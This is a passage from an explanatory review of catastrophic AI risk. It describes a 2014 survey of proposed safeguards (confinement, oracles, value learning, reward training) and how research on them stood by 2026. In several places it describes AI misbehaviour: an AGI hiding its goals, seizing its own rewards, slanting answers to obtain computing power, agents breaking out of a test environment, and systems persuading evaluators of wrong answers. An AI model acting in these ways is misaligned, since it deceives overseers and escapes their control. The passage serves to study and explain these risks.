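That is the survey's intelligence explosion with a predicted date, which some people who follow the evidence dispute. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with records of how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI. He found that the length of task AI could complete reliably at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and he attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour neat problems over messy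 work. But METR's estimate was about Anthropic, which has not released comparable data, so both findings may be correct. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He still considers it a clear mistake to plan without allowing for one, and the same reasoning appears in the survey's discussion of remote AGI. Anthropic itself told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz called this warning highly scary in *AI #193*.

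Some researchers were alarmed simply because no one had a method for aligning a superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. In September, Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reported his explanation that researchers had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and were not clearly on track to find one. He also said that the risk from present models was low. The same month, Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) counted him among the leading figures who had backed the warning. By November, Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security were in much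 better shape.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and blamed competition. He wrote that staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". That year Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, arguing that if it stopped, less cautious rivals would pull ahead. Sotala and Yampolskiy said people forget this difficulty, that one careful company does little good if others are careless. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, thinks that even success would be dangerous. In a post quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he wrote that if the companies did manage to control superintelligent machines, a tiny number of people would command all of them.

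The survey set aside the risk of people using AI to do harm, which may come sooner. Russell told AFP that misuse, such as a terrorist attack planned with AI, is the greater danger in the next year or two. He said a future AI that saw people as obstacles might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or hack into early-warning systems to start a nuclear war, but he does not think today's systems pose that threat.

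Some scientists outside the AI companies also called for early action because of what AI had done in their own subject. On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, asked it to declare an emergency. According to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'*, they reasoned that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which mathematicians had worked on for about ninety years, and that AI systems were matching the best human mathematicians in many areas and might soon pass them. Judging mostly from mathematics, they thought it highly likely that the systems were as strong in cybersecurity and in developing biological weapons. The signatories are well placed to judge how good AI has become at mathematics, but they have no special knowledge of what goals such systems will have, and the case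 for catastrophe depends on those goals as much as on ability. Their reason for acting early doesn't require that knowledge. They wrote that by the time the danger is obvious to the public, "it may be too late to act."

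## How the 2015 survey sorted and judged the proposed responses

By 2012, writers worried about AGI had suggested remedies ranging from new tax laws to a ban on faster computer chips, but nobody had compared them all. That November, Sotala, Yampolskiy and Luke Muehlhauser (2012) posted a draft of *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* on Less Wrong and gave readers a week to comment. They said they had not known all the proposals themselves and had never met anyone who did. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute (SI) at the time, and the three described their own comments as coming from an "SI-ish point of view". This matters because several of the verdicts rest on Yudkowsky's belief that human values are too complex and fragile for a machine to get roughly right.

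They hoped to publish the paper in a sequel to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book of academic essays. Instead the institute, by then renamed MIRI, released it as a technical report in July 2013, saying that 60 pages was too long for a journal. MIRI's newsletter *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013) lists it among the year's six new research papers. Sotala, who counted 82 pages, called it the first comprehensive survey of the field and said he had done the vast majority of the work. Muehlhauser now appeared only in the acknowledgements.

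The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström helped get the survey into a journal. In a July 2013 blog post, *Sotala och Yampolskiy om katastrofala AI-scenarier*, he recommended the report as compulsory reading for AI researchers. In March 2014 he organised a meeting on emerging technologies at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, and the academy's physics journal, *Physica Scripta*, published papers from the meeting. The survey appeared in the journal in December 2014 as a 33-page "invited comment".

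### One requirement for every proposal

Sotala and Yampolskiy first separate what society could do from what the designers of an AGI could do. They then divide the designers' options into external constraints, which limit an AGI from outside, and internal constraints, which are part of its design or goals. They measure almost everything against their requirement that a solution cover nearly all AGIs, not just some. They state this in a few lines, but the reasoning behind it runs through the whole paper:

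1. An AGI would give its owners great economic and military advantages, so many companies and governments will try to build one.
2. Precautions cost time or make the system less useful, so competitors will be tempted to skip them. James Miller, the economist, adds that each developer may reason that if it does not take a risk, somebody else will.
3. A single unsafe AGI with enough power could do worldwide harm, however well the others behave.
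4. A method that only careful teams use therefore leaves most of the danger in place.

The more projects there are, the safer each must be to keep the overall risk low. If each of *N* projects independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a 1% risk per project, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 90% over ten projects but only 37% over a hundred. To have a 90% chance over a hundred projects, each would have to keep its risk to about 0.1%.

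The calculation assumes that the projects fail independently, which is unlikely. Developers borrow each other's techniques, so a flaw in one system would probably turn up in many, and so would a good fix. If the projects all failed or succeeded together, the risk would stay at 1% however many there were. The third step is also questionable. If most AGIs were safe and could together overpower an unsafe one, a few unsafe AGIs might not cause a catastrophe. Sotala and Yampolskiy allow for this when they say that stopping unsafe AGIs would work as well as preventing them. But they also fear that the least constrained AGIs would win a soft takeoff, and in that case the safe majority would not last.

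In a hard takeoff, the first AGI could take control of the world before anyone finished a second, so one safe AGI would be enough if it came first. But precautions slow a team down, which makes a careful team less likely to be first. The requirement that nearly all AGIs be safe is therefore still sound, though for a hard takeoff it is better to say that the first AGI must be safe.

The survey's verdicts, in brief, are these:

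| Group | Proposal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Do nothing | Unjustified without great confidence that the danger is remote, minor or beyond help |
| Societal | Integrate AGIs into society through law, trade and shared values | Needs safe AGIs to enforce it, and a soft takeoff |
| Societal | Regulate research | Worth supporting, though the best method is unclear |
| Societal | Enhance human abilities | Could buy time |
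| Societal | Relinquish the technology | Not viable |
| External | Confine the AGI | A first line of defence, useless against superintelligence |
| External | Have AGIs police one another | Depends on the AGIs' own values |
| Internal | Build an "oracle" that only answers questions | A stepping stone |
| Internal | Program in an ethical theory | Too simple to capture human values |
| Internal | Value learning | The best long-term hope, if it can work |
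| Internal | Evolve or reward good behaviour | Unworkable |
| Internal | Copy the human mind | Easier than value learning, but less reliable |
| Internal | Build a guardian AGI | Some promise, but perhaps no easier than the main problem |
| Internal | Formal verification | Very important, possibly unachievable |
| Internal | Choose goals that make the system easier to control | Useful, but not enough alone |

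### Living with AGIs

Robin Hanson argued that people should care less about what AGIs want than about whether they obey the law. If AGIs respected property and got what they wanted through trade, humans could live well on a small share of a much richer world. Miller compares this to retirement, where younger people could band together and seize the savings of the old but don't. However, young people have a reason to protect pensions because they expect to grow old themselves, and an AGI would not have that reason. The survey does not mention this weakness in the comparison.

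Comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, does not guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. Sotala and Yampolskiy make this point to people who rely on the principle, using the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of British horses. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. There was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but after the engine arrived, that wage no longer paid for its feed. AGIs could also replace humans with better trading partners, or stay within the law while persuading people to sign away everything they owned.

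Ray Kurzweil hoped that AGIs would pick up good values from a society that had them. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that nobody has a reliable way of instilling values even in people. Some research suggests that therapy does little for psychopaths and may make them better at manipulating others, and most recruits to cults eventually leave. An AGI might also hide its real goals while people tried to teach it better ones. Integrating AGIs into society would therefore require enforcement, which humans could not keep up for long against machines more powerful than themselves. Since only safe AGIs could do it, Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that research should concentrate on making AGIs safe.

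Others hoped that people could keep up by improving themselves. The survey prefers one of these ideas, *uploading*, which means copying the information in a human brain into a computer and running the mind there. An uploaded research team could think much faster than everyone else, which would give it more time to work on safety. But nobody knew whether uploading would come before AGI. Yudkowsky compared uploading to turning a living bird into a passenger plane, which is much harder than learning aerodynamics and building a Boeing 747. The survey counters that a builder who knows no architecture can still copy a standing house.

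Uploads might also change in ways that people today would hate. Employers would make many copies of the best workers, so uploads that accepted being copied, or being deleted while another copy survived, would come to dominate. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGIs would eventually overtake uploads, so they expected uploading only to buy time.

### Rules, bans and the order of invention

The proposals for regulation differ mainly in how much they would forbid. Yampolskiy suggested review boards modelled on those that vet medical and social research at universities. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board with the power to stop projects that put human survival at undue risk. Grant Wilson, whose plan was perhaps the most detailed, proposed a treaty that would require governments to regulate or temporarily ban any line of research that experts decided justified a "reasonable level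 of concern". The law professor John McGinnis opposed these proposals and wanted governments to fund safety research instead.

The survey lists serious obstacles to regulating AGI internationally. No clear line divides narrow AI from AGI, so a regulator would struggle to say what the rules cover. A single country that refused to join could undo an international agreement, and AGI projects would be easier to hide than nuclear weapons programmes. Miller feared that a country losing the race to AGI might launch a nuclear first strike. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt thought that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI plain to everyone. Full AGI might then arrive before governments had finished negotiating, they thought.

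Rivalry is the main reason regulation might fail, but Sotala and Yampolskiy still support it, mainly because they consider an arms race one of the worst possible situations. They also note that countries have regulated many technologies internationally, though they do not claim that regulation would probably succeed.

Sotala and Yampolskiy are much more critical of relinquishment, the idea of giving up the technology altogether, which Butler and Joy had favoured. The environmental writer Bill McKibben cited as precedents that China gave up ocean seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that neither change was permanent, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. They know of no case in which people permanently abandoned a technology with as many uses as AGI would have.

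That is a fair objection to a permanent ban, but it does not settle much about a temporary one. Anyone who thinks the safety problem is hard but solvable would welcome a delay of even a few decades. The survey also judges the two policies by different standards, counting successes with narrower technologies in favor of regulation but requiring a precedent as broad as AGI for relinquishment. It contains little reply to Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, who argued that the growth of computing power depends on a few expensive chip factories that governments could easily find and regulate. Wilson's treaty, which falls under regulation, would allow temporary bans, so the later argument about a pause belongs to both categories.

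Some writers accepted that dangerous technologies would arrive and tried to influence the order in which technologies were developed. In 2002 Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He reasoned that someone would always violate a ban on a commercially valuable technology. A few violations matter little for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a partial ban still brings most of the benefit, but a single violation could be fatal if it released a machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence which invention comes first, though. Vaccines should arrive before biological weapons, and defences against tiny self-copying robots before the robots. His wish for an early superintelligence fitted this principle, since he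 thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually.

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later applied the principle within AI research, arguing that work on safety should outpace work on capability so that people develop safe superhuman AI before any other kind. Sotala and Yampolskiy like the goal but doubt that anyone knows what to speed up. For example, better communications technology would give a dangerous AGI more machines to reach, but might also make networks harder to attack. Yudkowsky thought developing AGI was dangerous until the safety problems were solved, whereas Goertzel and Pitt thought people should build it early, while hardware and tools were still primitive enough to keep progress gradual.

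Safety research can also make AI more capable, which blurs the distinction further. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses truthfulness as an example. A model can become more truthful by knowing more, by judging better how sure it should be, or by being more honest. Knowing more makes it more capable in general, so researchers who want a clear gain in safety would do better to work on the other two. The paper recommends that they report effects on both safety and capability and try to improve the ratio of safety to capability. This makes the principle measurable, but the ratio can improve while total danger rises if capability grows fast enough.

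*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes building the principle into an institution. An international body would develop AI designs that are safe from the outset and stop whenever it could not prove them safe, while the usual way of training large models would be restricted. The paper acknowledges that there is little evidence yet for such designs and that progress on them could be slow. Sotala and Yampolskiy had raised the same difficulty, that governments cannot favour a safer path until somebody identifies it.

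### Confinement and oracles

Confinement means running an AGI in a closed environment and limiting its contact with the outside world. David Chalmers explained that it can never be complete, because a perfectly sealed system would be useless if people could not observe it, and any observation lets out information that affects them. Yampolskiy suggested asking only "safe questions", ones that people could eventually have answered without help. For example, a medical researcher with two possible cancer treatments could ask which to test first. The answer would save time but would not introduce a treatment that people could not have found themselves.

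The writers whom Sotala and Yampolskiy review mostly agree that external constraints might contain a moderately capable AGI but would fail against a much more intelligent one. The survey still recommends work on cheap, ready-made confinement software, because a team that developed AGI unexpectedly might have no other safeguards prepared. The recommendation is cautious because a team with a basic tool might think it had taken enough precautions.

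If AGIs guarded one another, people would not have to guard something smarter than themselves. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, imagined a chain in which humans check a machine slightly smarter than they are, which checks one slightly smarter than itself, and so on. Goertzel and Pitt imagined a community of roughly equal AGIs that would stop any member that went wrong. Both plans assume that the guards have good values, and a shared design flaw could corrupt most of them at once. The survey therefore treats policing as a way to use AGIs that are already safe, since it would not produce safe ones.

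An *oracle* is an AGI that only answers questions. The survey classes it as an internal constraint but judges it much as it judges confinement. An oracle might still give bad advice for reasons of its own. For example, if more computing power would make its answers more accurate, it could slant its current answers to persuade people to provide some. The larger problem is that owners would not leave it as an oracle. Share-trading programs act within fractions of a second, so a firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose to one that did not. Armed forces face the same pressure, and were already moving from human operators who give each order to human supervisors who can only intervene.

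People may also stop checking the answers. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a warning about APACHE, a computer system that advised doctors. As the profession came to trust it, doctors might follow its recommendations automatically and find them hard to challenge, until the system was in effect making the decisions. An official who follows the machine also has an excuse if things go wrong. These problems make an oracle a poor permanent solution, but it could still help a team design something safer.

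### Value learning

If people will eventually let AGIs act freely, those AGIs need good goals. The obvious approach is to choose an ethical theory and program it in, but the survey finds all the proposed formulas too simple. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, and he wrote several of his stories to show how they fail. Utilitarianism, the view that one should produce the most happiness and the least suffering, fails in the same way as the goal of satisfying people's preferences, because a powerful machine could meet either goal by altering people's brains. Goertzel's formula was "maximize happiness, growth and choice".

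*Value learning* replaces the formula with a search. In a design by Daniel Dewey, who later worked on the 2015 list of research priorities, the AGI starts with many candidate descriptions of what people want and a probability for each. Each description is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number showing how good it is. The AGI revises the probabilities as it learns about people, and it rates an action by its average score across the candidates:

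value of action *a* = the sum, over every candidate *U*, of P(*U*) × *U*(result of *a*)

Suppose a machine estimates a 60% chance that villagers want a wood cleared and a 40% chance that they treasure it. Clearing it scores +10 if they want it gone and −50 if they treasure it, while leaving it alone scores 0. Clearing then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14, so the machine leaves the wood alone. It would clear the wood only if it became more than 83% sure that the villagers wanted this. Its uncertainty makes it cautious and gives it a reason to find out more before acting, which a machine with a fixed goal of clearing woods would not have.

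This depends on human wishes fitting into a utility function, and Sotala and Yampolskiy admit that they often do not. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no utility function can represent those preferences, because each drink would have to score higher than itself. People also change their minds and have wishes about their own wishes. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, but a machine that learned only from behaviour would conclude that it should supply the drug.

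Yudkowsky's answer was *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AGI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were, and would act on the wishes that converged. This deals with the addict, but one reading would require simulating everyone on Earth as they talked, learned and changed one another. The AGI would have to behave safely before it finished the simulation. There may also be several reasonable ways to extrapolate people's wishes that give different answers, with no objective way to choose between them.

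Goertzel and Pitt proposed that people work out their shared values together with the machines. They modeled this on a method used in South Africa near the end of apartheid, in which opponents explored possible futures in detail until they found one they could all live with. Their approach needs less computing, but a hard takeoff would leave no time for it, and in a large group anyone who stood to lose could block agreement.

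Sotala and Yampolskiy nevertheless consider value learning the most reliable long-term approach if researchers can make it work. It is the only attempt to give an AGI explicit goals that takes the complexity of human values seriously. Anyone who doubts that values are so complex, or that small errors would be disastrous, has less reason to rank it highly. Value learning alone also fails the survey's own test, because a method for building one AGI with good values does not make anyone else use it. Nick Tarleton, who favoured coherent extrapolated volition, dealt with this by assuming that there would be only one superintelligent AGI and that it would take control of the world. Without that assumption, value learning needs regulation, or it has to be cheap enough for competitors to adopt willingly. Sotala and Yampolskiy back both regulation and funding for safety research, but they do not explain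 how the two would combine to cover nearly every AGI.

### Rewards, evolution and human-like minds

Another group of proposals would let good behaviour develop without anyone specifying it. J. Storrs Hall hoped that competition among AGIs would favour honesty and long-term thinking, because dishonest machines would lose partners. The survey objects that the best strategy is often to look cooperative and cheat when one can get away with it. Cooperation is also advantageous mainly between equals. Studies find that people who feel powerful tend to value the less powerful less and feel less compassion for them, so AGIs might treat each other well while jointly exploiting humans.

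The survey rejected reinforcement learning, a method that AI companies later used widely in training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested teaching early AGIs to recognise human happiness and then using that as the reward for more advanced ones.

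Sotala and Yampolskiy object that the system's goal is then to maximise its total reward, regardless of how it obtains that reward. Good behaviour brings the most reward only while people control when rewards arrive. A system able to take over the source of its rewards could reward itself. One trained on human happiness could get the highest score by altering people so that they were always happy, even against their will. Hibbard withdrew his proposal for this reason.

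The survey's conclusion that training by reward is "unworkable" follows if the trained system wants reward. But the survey also mentions a sense of reinforcement from psychology, in which rewards create habits that persist even when other behaviour would bring more reward. A system trained in that sense might keep behaving well after it gained the power to reward itself, though it might also keep bad habits that its trainers had rewarded by mistake. The survey does not address which sense would describe an AGI, so its conclusion is too strong. Its wider objection to rewards and artificial evolution holds in both cases: good behaviour in tests does not show what a system will do in very different circumstances.

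Sotala and Yampolskiy view designs that imitate the human mind more favorably, because a machine built like a person might learn morality as people do. It could use an artificial neural network to learn moral principles too complicated to write as rules, or acquire virtues through practice. They rank this approach below value learning because a small departure from the human pattern might produce very different values. Humans are also an uncertain model, since many abuse power when they get it. Finally, developers would want machines that did better than people, and less human designs might perform better.

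### Proofs, guardians and modest goals

An AGI that improves itself might accidentally change its goals. Formal verification, or proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, could prevent this if the AGI proved that its goals would survive each change before making it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed a theoretical system, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite serves its goals.

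It is hard to state precisely what must be proved to show that a change to an AGI preserves respect for human values. Even in cryptography, where the claims are much less vague, attackers have broken communication protocols that had been proved secure. Those proofs were correct but relied on wrong assumptions about how the protocols would run in practice. The survey says a proof of value preservation might be impossible, but recommends attempting one on the grounds that nothing else would give high confidence. Such a proof would also not show whether the original goals were good.

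Goertzel's "AGI Nanny" would be a guardian AGI slightly cleverer than people. It would watch the world through surveillance and a large force of robots, stop anyone from building dangerous technology, and hand power to a more advanced successor after a set time. The proposal is one of the few that directly address the need to deal with nearly all AGIs. But Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that giving the guardian precise enough goals would be any easier than making an ordinary AGI safe. Its builders would also need an ethical way to put it in power.

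The remaining ideas are meant to make rebellion unattractive to an AGI even if its values are wrong. One is a high discount rate, which makes later rewards count for much less. If each step of delay halves a reward's worth, 100 points ten steps away are worth about 0.1 points now, so a long plot would be worth little to the AGI. But it could reach a distant goal through a series of short-term ones, and it might use up resources that people would need later.

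Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked at the Singularity Institute, suggested giving AGIs goals that are easy to satisfy. If an AGI already gets 99% of its maximum reward by cooperating, and would get nothing after a failed takeover, it should cooperate unless it is more than 99% sure of winning. The survey warns in a footnote that the same incentive could lead the AGI to hide anything that humans might mistake for misbehaviour. Competition is again the larger problem, because rivals would gain by loosening such limits on an AGI's goals.

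### Misuse and machine ethics

Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that deliberate misuse could be catastrophic, but they limit their survey to AGIs that cause harm even though their owners mean well.

The survey's focus on accidents, not misuse, affects its verdicts. Confinement and easily satisfied goals are valuable because they help an owner keep control of an AGI, which would also make them useful to a dictator. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that the first team to build a tool-like oracle could become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from creating an AGI. In a survey of accidents, this looks like a way to guard against the AGIs that other people might build. A survey that included misuse would also have to address who the team was and who could stop it.

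The survey also excluded some work on *machine ethics*, the field that tries to build computer systems able to make moral choices. It described two separate communities, one studying advanced AGIs and the other mostly studying near-term uses of existing AI. It cited the second only where its work seemed relevant to AGI, and left out most of its work on military robots because making a system safe on a battlefield is a narrower problem. Still, much of the survey's section on internal constraints is organised around a distinction from machine ethics, between programming in an ethical theory and letting good behaviour develop.

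The exclusion was reasonable given the survey's length. But it meant that newcomers relying on the survey to learn the field would find few studies of how existing systems treated people, although such studies could test ideas about machine values long before AGI arrived. Machine ethics differs from today's AI ethics, which focuses less on a machine's moral reasoning and more on the people and institutions behind it and whom their systems harm. Still, the survey separated future powerful systems from the systems people already use, as the later division between AI safety and AI ethics would.

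Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the later split between safety and ethics research. They used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped their co-authorships. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. Co-authorship doesn't capture all contact, since researchers can read work by people they never write with. About half of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in the sample had used vocabulary from both fields, so researchers are more divided in whom they work with than in what they write about.

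## What research on catastrophic AI risk covers in 2026

When Sotala and Yampolskiy finished their survey, research on catastrophic AI risk was mostly arguments about machines nobody knew how to build. It is now mostly experiments on AI systems people already use. Researchers have taken up some of the survey's proposals and dropped others, and they spend much of their time on dangers the survey set aside.

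### From proposals to engineering problems

A successor to the survey appeared in 2018, at a large AI conference this time and not in a physics journal. Everitt, Lea and Hutter, in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, credited Sotala and Yampolskiy with the earlier survey and wrote that the field had grown significantly since. Sotala and Yampolskiy had sorted proposals by what would keep an AGI safe: society, outside limits or its own design. Everitt and colleagues, who worked at the Australian National University, sorted the problems instead. They found the same ones recurring in the research agendas that OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and others had published in the meantime:

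- value specification, or getting an AGI to work towards the right goals
- reliability, or keeping it on those goals as it changes itself
- corrigibility, or making sure it cooperates when people try to fix a mistake in its design
- security against attackers
- safe learning, or avoiding fatal mistakes during training
- intelligibility, or understanding why a system decides as it does
- the legal, economic, political and military consequences of AGI

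Only the Future of Life Institute's agenda was broad enough to include society's responses, although they had made up a third of the survey's scheme. A practical reason for the narrowing was that researchers can test in a small computer game whether a program cheats to gain points, but they can't run that kind of experiment on a treaty. Everitt and colleagues found that the connection to AGI had "all but vanished" in an agenda from the University of California, Berkeley. They also thought reinforcement learning, which the survey had judged unworkable for safety, was the most promising way to develop AGI.

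In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) still knew of no technical agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. They offered four possible reasons. Existential safety concerns so many people, present and future, that no single researcher can easily pursue it. Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do. Science fiction had put academics off the subject. Finally, most work that might help to prevent extinction also helps with smaller, more concrete problems, so researchers use those problems to explain it. A count of research on catastrophe based on abstracts could therefore miss papers whose authors had a catastrophe in mind but didn't mention it.

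Critch and Krueger set out 29 research directions and described how each might do harm as well as good. They arranged them by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. Most of the familiar problems concern one person who wants one system to follow instructions. Critch and Krueger questioned whether solving those would be enough, since many companies and governments will run many systems that affect one another. Their list of dangerous social conditions includes races between developers, machines displacing people from the economy, and "human enfeeblement". They also argued that AI could cause extinction without ever reaching human-level general intelligence, whereas the survey had assumed that the risk was tied to AGI.

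### Governments and companies

In November 2023 Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and announced a government institute to test advanced AI. The United States, Japan, South Korea and others set up similar bodies. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names emphasize safety less, but both institutes still study the most capable models.

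The governments at Bletchley also asked for a regular scientific assessment, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), was published in February and drew on more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which come from widespread use of AI across society. Loss of control, the risk closest to the survey's subject, fills one of the report's eight sections on risk. The others cover criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, jobs and human autonomy.

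The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and damage to the environment. Bengio and colleagues left these out to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do and where the evidence is thinnest. For the rest, they pointed readers to a new United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July, has seven domains, which include human rights, the economy, the environment and child safety, as well as security. The division of labour between the two groups roughly follows the line between AI safety and AI ethics, though the UN panel's remit includes parts of both.

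Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and some of it was soon out of date. They wrote that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, and that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. By August 2026 OpenAI's agents were finishing some tasks of four to eight hours, though often with human help, and that summer some of them had broken out of a test environment. These events make the report's claim about current systems less reassuring, though they don't amount to a loss of control as the report defines it, where nobody has a clear way of regaining control.

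Twelve AI companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled that year, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). A typical framework names a dangerous ability, says how the company will test for it, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model has it. The frameworks cover much the same abilities: helping to make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems, and escaping human control.

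Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, point out that most frameworks contain no trigger for discrimination, so a model that gave much worse results for Black users in housing or hiring would not set off any safeguard. The two exceptions they found are Nvidia's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. The gap is understandable because the frameworks were written for severe and sudden dangers, but they also influence which tests companies pay for.

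How well the frameworks work is still uncertain. Most are voluntary, and Anthropic has dropped its pledge to stop developing models whose risks it could not control. A few governments, however, have begun to write parts of the frameworks into law.

### What became of the survey's ideas

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is the most useful modern counterpart to the survey. It lists priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on after a meeting in Singapore in May, and it divides them into four parts. Two of these, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release, correspond roughly to the survey's internal and external constraints. The third, risk assessment, has no equivalent in the survey because there was nothing to assess in 2014. The fourth, societal resilience, became a separate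 part only this year, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

| Idea in the survey | What became of it by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training by reward | Standard practice at AI companies |
| Value learning | Survives mainly within training on human judgements |
| Confinement | "Sandboxes" for AI agents, and research on "AI control" |
| AGIs that police one another | "Scalable oversight", in which AI systems check other AI systems |
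| Oracles | A small line of work on AI that predicts but does not act |
| Formal verification | Mostly "safety cases", which are structured arguments from evidence |
| Uploading | Absent from the main research agendas |
| Outlawing faster hardware | Proposals to certify data centres and build controls into hardware |

The biggest reversal is that developers now train models with a reward method similar to Bill Hibbard's abandoned proposal of 2001. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict what people will like, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Hibbard's proposal had the same two steps but used happiness instead of approval.

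The survey objected that a system trained this way would try to get the reward whether or not it behaved well. Something like this does happen. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. Early evidence also suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback. But these failures occur in useful products, whereas Sotala and Yampolskiy had expected a machine that seized control of its own rewards. They may still turn out to be right about much more powerful systems, but they were wrong to call the method "unworkable" for the systems of the past few years.

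The same report describes a second way training can go wrong, even if the rewards are perfect. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned the wrong lesson from correct feedback, and nobody could have known this from watching it in training.

Confinement has returned as a research topic because companies now sell agents that act on real computers. Casper and Mindermann want developers to run agents in sandboxes, closed environments that contain mistakes. An accompanying report on agents sets out principles such as "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Bengio and colleagues think the danger from a model depends on how critical the systems around it are, what channels it can act through and what it has permission to do.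 An agent with access to cloud computing might be able to copy itself to new machines, while a customer-service chatbot could not. Treating confinement as a matter of degree is a sensible answer to David Chalmers's point that a perfectly sealed system would be useless.

Researchers on AI control assume that a model may be working against its owners and ask whether monitoring, limits and checks would still prevent serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call the subject "nascent".

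Companies increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems internally, including in safety tests, although no one has established that the supervisors are safe. The survey had treated oversight by AIs as a way to use AGIs that were already safe. Casper and Mindermann warn that the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify this oversight, and they count methods for checking it among the most pressing priorities. Stuart Armstrong's thought experiment about a chain of ever-smarter guards had the same weakness, which is more urgent now that companies use AI oversight.

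Some researchers are also building on the oracle idea by trying to separate the ability to predict from the tendency to act, so that a system without goals of its own could help monitor agents that have them. Everitt and colleagues reported the survey's concern that competition would push owners to give such a tool more freedom, and the market for agents has so far supported that concern.

Research on catastrophic AI risk no longer covers uploading, the copying of brains into software. Silva and Oduro sort recent papers into 19 safety topics, none of which concerns uploading, and the Singapore priorities have no heading for it. Uploading was supposed to buy time before AGI arrived, but AI advanced much faster than brain scanning.

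The idea of banning faster chips has shifted to controlling how people use them, which is easier to defend because chips have so many harmless uses. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, lists certification of data centres, "speed limits", off-switches and controls built into hardware among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who now finances much of this work. These proposals still depend on chip production being concentrated enough for governments to regulate, as Gwern Branwen argued it was.

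### Misuse and resilience

Misuse, which Sotala and Yampolskiy covered in a few sentences, is now the most developed part of the subject. Casper and Mindermann report that AI systems have outperformed PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and that users can consistently get around the safeguards. Several developers added protections to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. However, a high test score does not show that a system would enable someone to build a weapon, and Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment limits what people can do.

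Research on the problem follows the steps a would-be attacker would have to take:

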